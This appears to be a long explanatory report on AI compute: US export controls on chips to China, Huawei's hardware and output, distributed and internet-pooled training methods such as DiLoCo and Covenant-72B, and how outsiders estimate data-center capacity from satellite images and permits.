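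Nobody has a good count of the chips smuggled into China. In *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, Blablová and Rahman (2025) thought that tens of thousands of high-performance Nvidia chips had probably reached China illegally in 2024. They put legal deliveries that year at about a million, mostly weakened versions such as the H20 and H800.

Smuggling has probably mattered more for Huawei's own chips. In 2024, Huawei got around the controls by buying about $500 million of wafers from TSMC through another Chinese company, Sophgo. McGuire estimates that TSMC made nearly three million AI dies for Huawei in 2023 and 2024, while Blablová and Rahman estimate over two million. Both estimates exceed the number of AI chips Huawei produced in 2025, and the higher one would do so even if each chip used two dies.

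Until recently, Chinese developers could legally use restricted American chips by renting them in data centers abroad, because the rules covered the sale of the hardware but not its rental. At the December hearing, Tim Scott, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, cited reports of Chinese developers doing this in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*).

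A new rule, in force since 19 November 2026, treats large rentals much more like exports. The Commerce Department bureau that administers the controls says the rule is meant to stop companies from using remote computing to get around existing restrictions (BIS, 2026). According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a supplier needs a licence if it knows the chips will go into a data center, anywhere in the world, that gives companies headquartered in China more than 12 million TPP in total. Linked data centers count as one, so an operator cannot avoid the limit by splitting a customer's chips between connected sites. The rule also requires licences for most exports of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for US companies.

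Twelve million TPP is equivalent to only about 760 H100s. At 40% utilisation, they would take more than ten years to complete the example run of 10^26 FLOP. But they could repeat DeepSeek-V3's final training run in about five months, so the exemption still allows a Chinese company to train a useful model abroad. Enforcement also depends on suppliers knowing who uses their customers' data centers.

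Congress has considered tighter controls. In July 2026, Senate leaders planned to add three bills to the annual defence bill, according to *Tech* (2026), an article on Senator Jim Banks' website. The AI Overwatch Act would give Congress a say in chip exports and ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for 18 months. The MATCH Act would press US allies to restrict their sales of chip-making equipment, and the Chip Security Act would require companies to track chips abroad. Much of the technology industry opposed the bills, and Democrats had just blocked debate on the defence bill for unrelated reasons.

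### CloudMatrix and Nvidia's rack

Huawei cannot match Nvidia's best chips, so it connects more of its own. Its CloudMatrix 384 puts 384 Ascend 910C chips into one scale-up domain, while Nvidia's NVL72 has 72 chips. The table combines specifications and estimates from Epoch AI, Blablová and Rahman, and *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* (Tech Buzz China and Cunningham, 2026).

| | CloudMatrix 384 | GB200 NVL72 |
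|---|---|---|
| Chips | 384 | 72 |
| Racks | 16 | 1 |
| Peak speed in H100-equivalents | 292 | 182 |
| Memory | 49 TB | 14 TB |
| Memory bandwidth | 1,230 TB/s | 580 TB/s |
| Link speed per chip | 400 GB/s | 900 GB/s |
| Power | about 550 kW | about 150 kW |
| Power per H100-equivalent | 1.9 kW | 0.8 kW |

On paper, Huawei's CloudMatrix system is 1.6 times as fast as Nvidia's GB200 system and has more than three times the memory, but it uses more than twice as much power for the same peak speed. To get the 32,000 H100-equivalents for the example run, a developer would need about 110 CloudMatrix systems and 60 MW, compared with 26 MW for GB200s. China has plenty of electricity, so its developers can supply the extra power more easily than most.

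Connecting 16 racks requires optical links. Copper wires are enough within a rack, but over longer distances the chips' electrical signals must be converted to light and back. The converters use power, take up space and break down, and a larger domain also needs more switches.

Huawei's next system, due in late 2026, will have 8,192 chips, over a hundred times as many as Nvidia's NVL72 rack. Epoch AI cautions against comparing the two numbers directly. In the NVL72 and Huawei's CloudMatrix 384, all chips can communicate at full speed at once. Huawei cannot do that with thousands of chips, so it will link 64 chips in a rack, 16 racks in a group, and eight groups in the system. Data for a distant chip will pass through shared links that may be congested. Huawei has not published the figures that would show how much this slows the system.

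The software therefore has to confine heavy traffic to chips that are near each other, and software is one of Huawei's weaknesses. Developers describe CANN, Huawei's counterpart to Nvidia's CUDA, as unstable and poorly documented. According to Epoch, DeepSeek tried to train a model called R2 on Ascend chips but could not complete a run even with Huawei's engineers on site, so it went back to Nvidia. DeepSeek's researchers measured the 910C at 60% of the H100's performance, below the 76% its specifications suggest.

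The size of the disadvantage depends on the task. Tech Buzz China and Cunningham estimate that one of Nvidia's GB300 chips does about as much inference as three of Huawei's newest chips, the Ascend 950DT, and as much training as eight to ten. The gap is wider in training because training depends more on raw arithmetic and Huawei's clusters lose time to failures and communication.

### How many chips Huawei can make

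Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026, up from 800,000 in 2025. Memory is the scarcest part, so Epoch estimates how much Huawei can obtain from each source and then how many chips that memory could supply. The last column below applies Epoch's speed ratios to each type of chip.

| Chip | Source of memory | Number in 2026 | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Slower memory, probably Chinese, instead of HBM | 750,000 | 380,000 |
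| Ascend 910C | Foreign HBM, stockpiled or smuggled | 430,000 | 330,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 | 120,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Smuggled HBM | 80,000 | 40,000 |

The column adds up to 870,000, close to Epoch's total of 880,000. Epoch expects Nvidia to sell 5.9 million chips in 2026, worth 23 million H100-equivalents. Huawei would therefore make a quarter as many chips as Nvidia, but they would provide less than 4% as much computing power. That figure reaches only 6% at the extremes of Epoch's uncertainty ranges.

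Huawei stockpiled much of its foreign memory just before the controls took effect. Epoch starts with 13 million stacks of 16 GB each and assumes that Huawei got 80% of them. It then subtracts what Huawei used in late 2024 and 2025, and allows for a fifth of chips failing during packaging. The remainder is enough for 280,000 910Cs. Smuggled memory accounts for the other 150,000, but Epoch calls that estimate highly speculative. Epoch based it on unusually high revenue at two distributors, which it converted into memory at an assumed price.

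Half of the 1.5 million chips have no HBM. Huawei designed the 950PR for processing a user's prompt, a part of inference that needs a lot of arithmetic but less memory bandwidth. These chips probably add less to China's training capacity than the table suggests.

Epoch expects the stockpile to run out in 2026. With Chinese HBM alone, Nvidia's output of computing power this year would be nearly 200 times Huawei's, because Nvidia has 73 times as much usable HBM and its chips get 2.7 times as much computing power from each gigabyte. Epoch expects Nvidia's lead in memory to shrink to 11 times by 2028 as Chinese manufacturers expand, but its lead in computing power per gigabyte to grow to nine times. Huawei would then make about 1% as much computing power as Nvidia. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic HBM supply that year, at a cost of more than $40 billion, its output would reach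 only about 11% of Nvidia's.

McGuire reached a similar result a year earlier from the two companies' published plans. Even assuming Huawei would make two million chips in 2026, McGuire put its output at 4% of Nvidia's. Both analyses leave out other Chinese designers, such as Cambricon, which shipped about 142,000 chips in 2025, but they also leave out Google's and Amazon's chips.

All the chips Huawei makes in 2026 will together have about half the computing power that OpenAI alone used at the end of 2025, and Huawei has to divide them among many customers.

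### Horinger and Z.ai's gigawatt site

Huawei has nevertheless built a site large enough for a frontier-scale training run. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates that the company's campus in Inner Mongolia has 81,000 H100-equivalents and 170 MW of power for computing. Epoch infers that three buildings are running from satellite images that show moving cooling fans and, at one building, parked cars. It estimates computing capacity from the reported number of chips each building can hold and a reported occupancy rate of about 76%. A fourth building was due to open in late December, which would bring the total to 104,000 H100-equivalents.

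Colossus 2 has 18 times the capacity of Horinger, but the Chinese site could still complete the example run of 10^26 FLOP. Huawei has reported 30% utilisation in a well-tuned run on about 6,000 Ascend chips. If Horinger matched that and lost 25% to 60% of its time to failures and restarts, the example run would take two to four months. This assumes that Huawei could use all three buildings for one model, which would leave no capacity there for anyone else.

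Z.ai, which develops the GLM models, reportedly has a much larger site. *Z.ai powers up a 1-gigawatt AI data center* (James, 2026) describes a report that the company has finished building a 1 GW center that uses only Chinese chips and has switched on part of it. How much is running is unconfirmed, and power capacity is a poor guide to the number of chips installed.

The site is unlikely to be full soon. At the power per H100-equivalent that Epoch estimates for Horinger's present and planned buildings, a gigawatt would support 280,000 to 480,000 H100-equivalents, a third to a half of what Huawei will make in 2026. According to the same report, Z.ai has several clusters of 10,000 Chinese chips. If those are 910Cs, each cluster would need about 16 MW, so ten clusters would use less than a fifth of the site's power.

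### Models trained on Chinese chips

Chinese developers have mostly trained on foreign hardware. Blablová and Rahman looked at 130 Chinese language models from 2017 to 2024 and found that more than 90% were trained on Western chips. The first language model reportedly trained entirely on Chinese hardware, iFLYTEK's Spark 3.5, came out in January 2024.

The strongest example so far is LongCat 2.0, which the delivery company Meituan trained on more than 50,000 Chinese chips and announced in June 2026. The model has 1.6 trillion parameters but uses about 48 billion for each token, and it was trained on 35 trillion tokens. That comes to about 10^25 FLOP of training compute, three times as much as DeepSeek-V3. Tech Buzz China and Cunningham estimate that the run took about 33 days.

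Meituan probably used Huawei's older 910B or something similar, because it said its chips had less memory than the 80 GB of an H800, which rules out the 910C and the 950 series. It designed its LongCat model around this limit, for example by storing common patterns of tokens in memory so the chips didn't have to compute them each time. Meituan also reported that the training run finished without having to return to an earlier saved state after an error. Chinese chips can therefore support a large and stable training run, but LongCat's benchmark results are close to those of Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, a small, inexpensive model, and well below those of the leading models.

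DeepSeek's V4, released in preview in April 2026, is weaker evidence. DeepSeek adapted it to run on Ascend chips and, according to Reuters, used them for part of the training, though Huawei did not specify which part. DeepSeek's founder reportedly told investors the company had about 16,000 Huawei chips. Tech Buzz China and Cunningham conclude that this is enough to serve DeepSeek's customers and do much of the reinforcement learning, but does not show where pretraining took place. DeepSeek and Moonshot still appear to keep Nvidia chips for their most important runs.

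Training a stronger model on Chinese hardware looks feasible. Tech Buzz China and Cunningham estimate that Moonshot's Kimi K3 took about 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP to train, assuming it used as much text as LongCat. A cluster of 50,000 Ascend 950DTs could complete that run in about 49 days, compared with five days for the same number of GB300s. The final run may be only a fifth of the computing needed to develop such a model, in which case the developer would need the cluster for much of a year.

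### Whether the controls work

McGuire and Epoch AI argue that the controls have preserved a large American lead in computing power, and the production figures support this. Huawei's chips are slow largely because SMIC lacks advanced lithography, and scarce largely because Huawei lacks memory. US rules restrict both. DeepSeek has repeatedly named access to computing power as its biggest constraint. The most recent example McGuire cites is DeepSeek's December 2025 paper on V3.2.

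Critics reply that the controls push China to build a separate supply chain. Companies that can no longer rely on Nvidia have to buy from Huawei, and their money and bug reports help Huawei improve its products. Jensen Huang put Nvidia's share of the Chinese market at 50% in May 2025, down from about 90% before the controls. In 2026, shares in the memory maker CXMT rose nearly 500% on their first day of trading, and ByteDance signed a $7 billion supply agreement with the company. Huang, whose company would profit from looser rules, has also said that China is "very, very close" behind.

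The controls have probably helped Chinese suppliers find customers, but Huawei already has more demand than it can meet, so extra customers do little for its output until it gets more memory and better manufacturing. China also wanted its own chips before 2022. A 2017 government plan listed hardware as a weak point, and Beijing's refusal to let in most of the H200s suggests it would keep developing its own chips even if Washington dropped the controls. The critics' argument is stronger for the 2030s. By then, Chinese factories may make enough memory, and Huawei plans to get around its lithography problem by stacking layers of processor circuits. It is starting with phone chips in 2026 and plans the first Ascend chip of this kind for 2030.

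The other objection is that strong Chinese models have appeared anyway, typically a few months behind the leading American ones. Tech Buzz China and Cunningham suggest that the controls increasingly affect how Chinese developers design their models rather than whether they can build them. This fits what LongCat and DeepSeek's models show about working with limited hardware. The objection is fair against anyone who expected the controls to stop Chinese developers from training good models. It has less bearing on the leaders' advantage, which depends on their total computing power, not just the amount used in the final training run.

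Chinese developers have also used Nvidia chips, including some from before the controls, weakened versions that were legal at the time, smuggled chips and rented ones. Two of the main sources of foreign hardware for Huawei and its customers are now shrinking. The stockpile of memory is nearly gone, and data centers abroad that already serve large Chinese customers have until mid-February 2027 to get a licence. If the new licensing rule holds and Beijing keeps restricting H200 imports, Chinese models trained later in 2027 will be much better evidence of what developers can do with domestic chips.

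## Training one model across many sites or over the internet

A developer that cannot get enough chips or power in one place can spread a training run over several sites. A large company can link its own data centers with dedicated fibre, or many separate owners can pool their chips over ordinary internet connections. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) suggests calling the first approach "distributed" and the second "decentralised", though other writers call both "decentralised". Linking a company's own sites mostly requires laying enough cable, but pooling chips over the internet needs a different training method and has so far produced much smaller models.

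### One company, several sites

Microsoft has two Fairwater datacentre sites, one in Wisconsin and one near Atlanta that began operating in October 2025. According to Microsoft's *Infinite scale* (2025), the Fairwater design can put hundreds of thousands of Blackwell chips on a single network, and dedicated fibre connects the sites to each other and to older supercomputers. *From Wisconsin to Atlanta* reports that Microsoft built the sites so far apart because of land and power. Both articles explain the purpose of the link, but neither reports results from a training run that used it.

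Google split the training of Gemini 2.5 among several nearby buildings, and Nvidia tested training a 340-billion-parameter model across two data centers 1,000 km apart. Both examples come from Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?*, which works through a much more extreme case, a 10 GW training run split among 23 sites in the eastern United States. Each site would be next to a gas power station with 300 to 800 MW of spare capacity, and 4,800 km of fibre would connect them. The run would use ordinary data parallelism, with the sites exchanging gradients after every step.

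The run would take about 100 days and use 5 × 10^28 FLOP, a hundred times as much as Grok 4. Epoch assumes a model with 72 trillion parameters and a batch of 1.1 billion tokens, so each step takes 4.8 seconds. To delay training by no more than 5%, the sites have to finish each exchange in about a quarter of a second. Light takes only 24 milliseconds to travel the length of the fibre. With 16 bits per parameter and links of 6 petabits per second between neighbouring sites, sending the data takes

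72 trillion × 16 bits ÷ 6 petabits per second = 0.19 seconds

and the whole exchange takes about 0.22 seconds. Each link would have 30 times the capacity of MAREA, a transatlantic cable. Even so, Epoch puts the cost of the network at $410 million, less than 1% of the $90 billion for the buildings. The chips would cost another $150 billion.

The batch size is the least certain assumption, because Epoch extrapolated it from much smaller runs. If the largest efficient batch were a quarter of that size, each step would take 1.2 seconds and the exchange would add 18% to the training time. Four times the bandwidth would reduce the added time to 6%. At Epoch's prices, the network would still cost less than $900 million.

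Epoch nevertheless expects companies to choose single large campuses when they can. Long-distance links can fail, cables across several states need many permits, and future training methods may need more communication than today's. But a utility can take more than 55 months to process a request for a connection above 200 MW, and few places could supply 10 GW. Epoch expects companies that need that much power to link several sites.

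### How DiLoCo reduces the traffic

Few owners of smaller clusters can lay their own fibre. Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *DiLoCo*, proposed a method for groups of chips with poor connections between them. DiLoCo is the best-known form of low-communication training, in which the groups exchange updates rarely. One round works as follows:

1. Every group starts with the same parameters, θ.
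2. Each group trains its copy for H steps on its own share of the data, without contacting the others. Group i ends up with parameters θᵢ.
3. Each group sends the difference between where it started and where it ended, θ − θᵢ.
4. The groups average these differences, use the average to update θ, and start the next round from the result.

The update rule is

Δ = average of (θ − θᵢ) over all groups

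v_new = μ × v + Δ

θ_new = θ − η × (Δ + μ × v_new)

where η sets the size of the update and v, the momentum, is a running total of past differences in which older ones count for less. Google's researchers typically set μ to 0.9. With μ = 0 and η = 1, the rule simply averages the groups' parameters, but the model learned better with momentum.

In the main experiment, eight groups trained a model with 150 million parameters and exchanged differences every 500 steps. The model's perplexity, a measure of how poorly it predicts the next token, was 15.02. Conventional training on the same amount of data, with an exchange at every step, did slightly worse at 15.30. Exchanging every 1,000 steps instead of every 50 raised perplexity by only 2.9%.

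Groups can also compress what they send. In *Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication*, Douillard, Donchev and colleagues (2025) sent each difference as 4-bit numbers and saw no loss of quality. The table applies both savings to the earlier example of a 70-billion-parameter model on 100-megabit connections. It counts only communication and assumes the groups can compress traffic in both directions.

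| Exchange | Data per exchange | Average time per step | Time for a million steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every step, 16-bit numbers | 280 GB | 6.2 hours | 710 years |
| Every 500 steps, 16-bit numbers | 280 GB | 45 seconds | 17 months |
| Every 500 steps, 4-bit numbers | 70 GB | 11 seconds | 4 months |

Each exchange in the last row would still stop training for an hour and a half. Streaming DiLoCo avoids most of that wait by sending a few layers at a time while the chips keep training. In simulations with a 100-billion-parameter model, links of 1 to 5 gigabits per second were enough to keep the chips computing 95% of the time, while conventional data parallelism needed about 300 gigabits per second.

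These versions still make every group wait for the slowest. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), from Google, removes that requirement. A central program collects updates from whichever groups are ready, allows a short grace period for the others, and gives more weight to groups that have processed more data. If a group breaks down, the others continue and the broken group catches up later. In a simulation of 1.2 million chips, each failing about once a year, the system with eight groups did useful work 88% of the time, compared with 58% for conventional training that can drop broken chips and continue. Models with 5 billion parameters scored about the same with either method.

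*Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) reports that Google also used the method to train a 12-billion-parameter model across four US regions, over links of 2 to 5 gigabits per second, and that training was more than 20 times faster than with conventional synchronisation. Different groups of chips can be from different generations, so a company can add older hardware to a run.

### Covenant-72B

The largest test of pooled training by March 2026 was Covenant-72B, a language model with 72 billion parameters trained on about 1.1 trillion tokens. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes a run that anyone with suitable hardware could join or leave at any time. Each participant needed at least eight Nvidia B200 (Blackwell) chips. At least 70 participants contributed over the whole run, with an average of 16.9 and a maximum of 20 in each round.

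When anyone can participate, some contributions may be faulty or dishonest. A program called Gauntlet tested samples of the submitted updates to see whether they improved the model. Gauntlet gave participants a negative score if their update helped more on random data than on the data they were supposed to train on, a sign that they had copied someone else's work. The system also scaled updates to a similar size so no participant could dominate the average. The Bittensor blockchain coordinated the participants and their rewards.

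The groups exchanged updates every 30 steps, much more often than in the original DiLoCo experiment, but compressed them far more. They divided the parameters into blocks of 4,096 and sent only the 64 largest changes in each. Every change took 2 bits for its value and 12 for its position in the block. The compression was therefore

(4,096 × 32 bits) ÷ (64 × 14 bits) = 146 times

Each participant kept a record of what it had not sent and added most of it to the next update, so small changes could accumulate until they were large enough to send.

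Each round took 20 minutes of computing and 70 seconds of communication, so the chips spent 94.5% of the time computing. The figure was about 82% for INTELLECT-1, a 10-billion-parameter model that the company Prime Intellect trained over the internet in 2024, although its groups exchanged updates only every 100 steps.

Lidin and colleagues report that participants' connections ran at no more than 500 megabits per second for downloads and 110 for uploads. Those speeds are too slow for the reported 70-second exchange. A compressed update for 72 billion parameters is about 2 GB, and downloading 19 of them at 500 megabits per second would take ten minutes. If the figures are actually in megabytes, the downloads would take about 75 seconds, which is close to the reported time. In that case, the participants probably had connections of about 4 gigabits per second, which are common in data centers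 but not in homes.

The table compares the result with two models trained in conventional clusters, Meta's LLaMA-2-70B and LLM360's K2 (unrelated to Moonshot's Kimi models), and with two earlier internet runs that admitted only approved participants. Training compute is six operations per parameter per token. The last four rows give the percentage of correct answers on multiple-choice tests.

| | Covenant-72B | K2 | LLaMA-2-70B | INTELLECT-1 | Consilience |
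|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained | Over the internet | In one cluster | In one cluster | Over the internet | Over the internet |
| Parameters | 72 billion | 65 billion | 70 billion | 10 billion | 40 billion |
| Tokens | 1.1 trillion | 1.4 trillion | 2 trillion | 1 trillion | 1.2 trillion |
| Training compute (FLOP) | 4.8 × 10^23 | 5.5 × 10^23 | 8.4 × 10^23 | 6 × 10^22 | 2.9 × 10^23 |
| MMLU (academic subjects) | 67.1 | 65.5 | 65.6 | 32.7 | 24.2 |
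| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 56.8 | 53.8 | 57.4 | 44.8 | 31.1 |
| HellaSwag (everyday situations) | 80.6 | 82.9 | 84.3 | 70.3 | 63.7 |
| WinoGrande (resolving pronouns) | 75.9 | 76.4 | 80.4 | 63.3 | 57.0 |

Covenant-72B performs about as well as the two centrally trained models and much better than the earlier models trained over the internet. The comparison does not isolate the effect of the training method, because the models learned from different data. The last stage of Covenant-72B's training used a higher-quality mixture that included instructions, code and mathematics, which may have helped on some tests. LLaMA-2 dates from 2023, so matching it in 2026 shows that the method works but does not show that it can compete with the leading models.

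### The gap to the frontier

Epoch speculatively estimates that Grok 4 used about 1,000 times as much training compute as Covenant-72B, and it estimates that GPT-5 used 140 times as much. Even DeepSeek-V3 used seven times as much. If the largest runs have kept growing 5× a year since Grok 4 came out in July 2025, they now use close to 10,000 times as much compute as Covenant-72B.

The run was also cheap enough that a single large university grant could have paid for it. At 40% utilisation, it would take 330,000 H100-hours, or about $900,000 at the October rental price.

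Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) found that the compute used in internet-wide training runs had grown about 20× a year since 2020. If that trend and the growth in frontier compute both continued, internet-wide runs would catch up with the frontier in about five and a half years. Covenant-72B does not fit that trend well. It used eight times as much compute as INTELLECT-1 had about 15 months earlier. That is growth of roughly 5× a year, no faster than the frontier.

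### What is lost with more groups

When groups train separately, their copies drift apart, and averaging them loses some of what each has learned. *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (Charles, Teston et al., 2025) measured this effect for groups that exchanged updates every 30 steps. The table shows how much higher or lower the loss was than with conventional training on the same number of tokens.

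| Parameters | 2 groups | 4 groups | 8 groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35 million | +0.7% | +2.0% | +3.9% |
| 550 million | +0.2% | +0.7% | +1.7% |
| 2.4 billion | −0.1% | +0.3% | +1.1% |
| 10 billion | −0.2% | +0.3% | |

Training with two groups carried no penalty at the larger model sizes, which is encouraging for a company with two big sites. With more groups, the penalty shrinks as models grow, though with four groups it was no smaller at 10 billion parameters than at 2.4 billion. Frontier models are much larger than any of these, so any estimate of their penalty is a guess.

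Epoch converts the results into compute and finds that a developer using eight groups instead of one needs 1.5 times as much compute for the same result. If every further eightfold increase in groups multiplied the compute needed by 1.5 again, 10,000 groups would need six times as much as one group. Epoch calls this a naive extrapolation.

Memory is a harder limit for small contributors. In DiLoCo every group holds the whole model, and at 16 bytes per parameter the training state of a 72-billion-parameter model needs 1.15 TB, compared with the 1.5 TB or so available on eight B200s. A model the size of DeepSeek-V3 would need 11 TB, most of the memory in an NVL72 rack, which costs about $3 million. DiLoCo also stores the shared parameters and the momentum, which raises memory use for parameters and optimiser data by two thirds. Streaming DiLoCo keeps most of this extra data in the server's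 ordinary memory, which reduces the additional memory needed on the chips to about 2% for a 100-billion-parameter model.

Contributors with less memory can each take a few layers instead, as in pipeline parallelism. The startup Pluralis Research has trained an 8-billion-parameter model this way, compressing the data that passes between layers by a factor of up to 100. *Decentralised AI Training and Inference with BlockTrain* (Toth and Oprisa, 2026) describes a method that gives each block of layers its own training goal, so a worker can improve one block without waiting for the others. On a small text dataset, the method reached a loss of 1.36, close to the 1.32 of conventional training, and each worker used only a few gigabytes of memory. In the paper's simulations, quality fell sharply when fewer than about 60% of the updates arrived on time.

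### Work that tolerates slow links

Reinforcement learning works better over slow links than pretraining does. Most of the chips generate solutions to problems. They need a recent copy of the model, but they send back only text and a little data about it. Their copy can be two to five updates old, so they keep working while the next one arrives. Running a model also takes about 2 bytes of memory per parameter, an eighth of what training takes.

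Prime Intellect used this approach for INTELLECT-2, a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model. Contributors ran more than 800 machines, and the chips that generated solutions did four times as much computing as those that updated the model. Slow links still impose some limits, because a copy of the model is 64 GB at 16 bits per parameter and takes 85 minutes to download at 100 megabits per second. A trillion-parameter model would take nearly two days.

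Writing synthetic training data is similar, and separate small experiments need no connection between sites. These activities take up much of a frontier developer's computing, so the developer can already spread a lot of its work over several sites without a new training method.

### Who gains from multi-site training

The companies that already own the most chips benefit first from multi-site training. They can build where power is available, and they lose little by splitting a run among a few large sites.

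A developer that rents chips may also gain from splitting a run across sites. If it cannot find 32,000 H100s together, it could do the 10^26 FLOP run at eight sites with 4,000 each. With Epoch's penalty of 1.5, the run would need 104 million chip-hours and cost $285 million at the October price. That is $95 million more than on one cluster at the same price, but slightly less than the $315 million one cluster would cost at the rate Google agreed to pay SpaceX. The developer would also have to wait 50% longer or rent 48,000 chips. This could help a well-funded company when large clusters are scarce, but frontier training would still be expensive.

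Pooling among small owners looks much less promising at this scale. Eight Blackwell chips provide about as much compute as 20 H100s, so the same run would need 1,600 participants like those that trained Covenant-72B if pooling lost no efficiency. With Epoch's sixfold penalty, it would need nearly 10,000, all staying for 90 days.

Epoch looked at two precedents for networks that large. At its peak, Folding@home, a volunteer project that simulated proteins, had enough computing power for a training run of about 2 × 10^25 FLOP in 100 days. But its volunteers' computers could work on small, separate tasks, whereas most home computers could not hold a large model. Bitcoin miners have built about $30 billion of equipment, and that sum would pay for a gigawatt AI site, but miners earn money from their equipment. Epoch concludes that pooled training is technically feasible at frontier scale but unlikely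 to gather enough chips this decade.

Contributors to a pooled model usually have no comparable income, because anyone can use the finished model if its parameters are public. *Unextractable Protocol Models* (Long, Koneputugodage and colleagues, 2026) proposes that each participant hold only part of the model, so that the group can charge for access and share the revenue. The system regularly changes the parts in ways that cancel out across the whole model, so parts collected at different times do not fit together. This added only 1.6% to training time, but the team tested it on models with about a billion parameters or fewer.

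A pool that solved the payment problem would still need people who can design a model, prepare its data and do the experiments that come before the final training run. Covenant AI and Prime Intellect have such people, but their networks mainly supply chips. For now, a small developer that wants a competitive model will probably get a better one by adapting an open-weight model than by recruiting thousands of partners to train its own.

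## What outsiders can see of a large training run

The example run of 10^26 FLOP would use as much electricity as tens of thousands of American homes for three months, so its site would be hard to hide. A research institute with satellite images can find many of the world's big AI sites and estimate their computing power fairly well, but it can seldom tell whether the chips are training a model or which model they are working on.

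### Why hardware is easier to watch than code

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) argues that compute suits oversight better than the other inputs to AI because of four properties. It is detectable, since tens of thousands of chips need large buildings, cooling, power and permits. It is excludable, since whoever holds a chip can keep others from using it. It is quantifiable, since chips have known speeds and an inspector can count them. Its supply is also concentrated in a few companies, such as TSMC and ASML.

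Algorithms are much harder to control, because anyone can copy one once it is published. Sastry and colleagues give the example of RSA, an encryption method that the US government tried and failed to restrict in the 1970s. They rate each input, and the finished model, on all four properties.

| | Compute | Data | Algorithms | Skilled people | Trained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detectability | High | Low | Low | Medium | Low |
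| Excludability | High | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Quantifiability | High | Medium | Medium | Low | Low |
| Supply concentration | High | Low | Medium | Medium | High |

These ratings are judgements, not measurements. The last column helps explain the case for overseeing training as well as use. A finished model is easy to copy, and each copy runs on relatively few chips, so a regulator is more likely to notice the model during training.

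How much an outsider can learn about a large training run without the owner's help depends on how easily the computing can be detected and measured. Sastry and colleagues distinguish the amount of computing a cluster can do from the amount used to train a particular model. Someone who knows a cluster's capacity can work out whether it could have trained a model of a given size, but needs other evidence to establish that it did.

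### The footprint of the example run

An Nvidia server with eight H100s needs up to 10.2 kW, so 32,000 chips need up to 41 MW. Epoch AI's *Methodology* adds 14% for other computing equipment, then 20% to 40% for cooling and other overheads, which brings the peak to 56 to 65 MW. Sites typically average 60% to 80% of their capacity, according to Epoch AI, so the average draw would be 34 to 52 MW. A reasonable round figure is 45 MW, or 1.4 kW per chip with cooling included.

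Newer chips need less power for the same work. Epoch estimates that a building with about 50,000 Blackwell chips at OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, needs up to 147 MW, or 2.9 kW per chip. The table applies that ratio to the example run and to a site with a total capacity of one gigawatt.

| | Chips | Peak power, cooling included | Average draw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example run on H100s | 32,000 | 56–65 MW | 34–52 MW |
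| Example run on Blackwells | 12,600 | 37 MW | 22–30 MW |
| Gigawatt site with Blackwells | 340,000 | 1,000 MW | 600–800 MW |

The gigawatt site would be easy to notice anywhere. Epoch lists only two sites whose computing equipment alone needs more than a gigawatt: Colossus 2 and Amazon's New Carlisle site, which Anthropic uses. A site of this size could finish the example run in just over three days.

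The example cluster would be much less conspicuous. Sastry and colleagues cite an estimate that about 140 data centers worldwide had a capacity above 100 MW in 2023, and this cluster would have been too small to be one of them. In 2024, Epoch counted nearly 300 data centers in Northern Virginia, averaging about 17 MW each. A 45 MW site there would have been larger than most, but not remarkable.

A run that uses a fixed amount of computation also becomes harder for outsiders to see each year. If energy efficiency keeps improving by 1.34× a year, the rate Pilz and colleagues found for leading AI supercomputers, the example run will need only about 10 MW in five years. Training with lower-precision numbers also takes fewer chips. Epoch believes most frontier developers now train with 8-bit numbers, which would halve the example cluster to 16,000 H100s at the same utilisation.

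Sastry and colleagues warned that spreading training over many data centers could make it harder to detect. A run split across eight sites with 4,000 H100s each would draw less than 6 MW per site.

### Estimating capacity from fans and permits

Epoch AI learns of new sites from news reports, company announcements and other databases, and sometimes spots one while looking at a neighbouring site. After a newspaper reported on Amazon data centers in Mississippi, Epoch searched satellite images of the county for cleared land and recognised the buildings because they resembled an Amazon data center in Indiana.

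From above, a data center can look like a warehouse. Epoch AI tells them apart by the cooling equipment around the building or on its roof, the rows of backup generators and the nearby electrical substation. To tell whether a building is in use, Epoch looks for signs such as water vapour above the cooling towers, or the moving fans and parked cars at Horinger. This kind of monitoring does not require an intelligence agency's budget. Commercial images cost from about $15 to several hundred dollars per square kilometre, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*.

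Nearly all the electricity that chips use turns into heat, so the cooling equipment gives an estimate of their power:

power for computing = capacity of each cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

The overhead allows for heat from other sources, such as lighting and power supplies. Epoch estimates a unit's capacity from the number and diameter of its fans and the area it covers. It derived this relationship from the specifications of hundreds of products.

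The next step is to estimate the number of chips:

number of chips = power for computing ÷ power per chip

where the power per chip includes its share of the server and other computing equipment. Epoch sometimes knows the type of chip from a company's statements. Otherwise it infers the type from what the owner had recently bought, assuming that chips start running about three months after their sale. It would expect a Google site that opened in early 2026 to contain Google's sixth- and seventh-generation TPUs, for example.

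A mistake about the chips can matter as much as one about the cooling. Epoch's figures imply that the computing equipment at Abilene needs 0.81 kW per H100-equivalent, compared with 1.2 kW at Google's Omaha site, which mixes older and newer TPUs, and 2.1 kW at Horinger. Two buildings with identical cooling could therefore differ in computing power by more than a factor of two.

Outsiders can check their estimates against permits and company statements. Companies usually need an air-quality permit for backup diesel generators, and the application often gives the number and size of the generators. That used to be a good guide to a site's peak power, but the largest AI sites increasingly have less backup capacity than they would need to run at full power. Companies also change their plans after filing for a permit.

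### How accurate the estimates are

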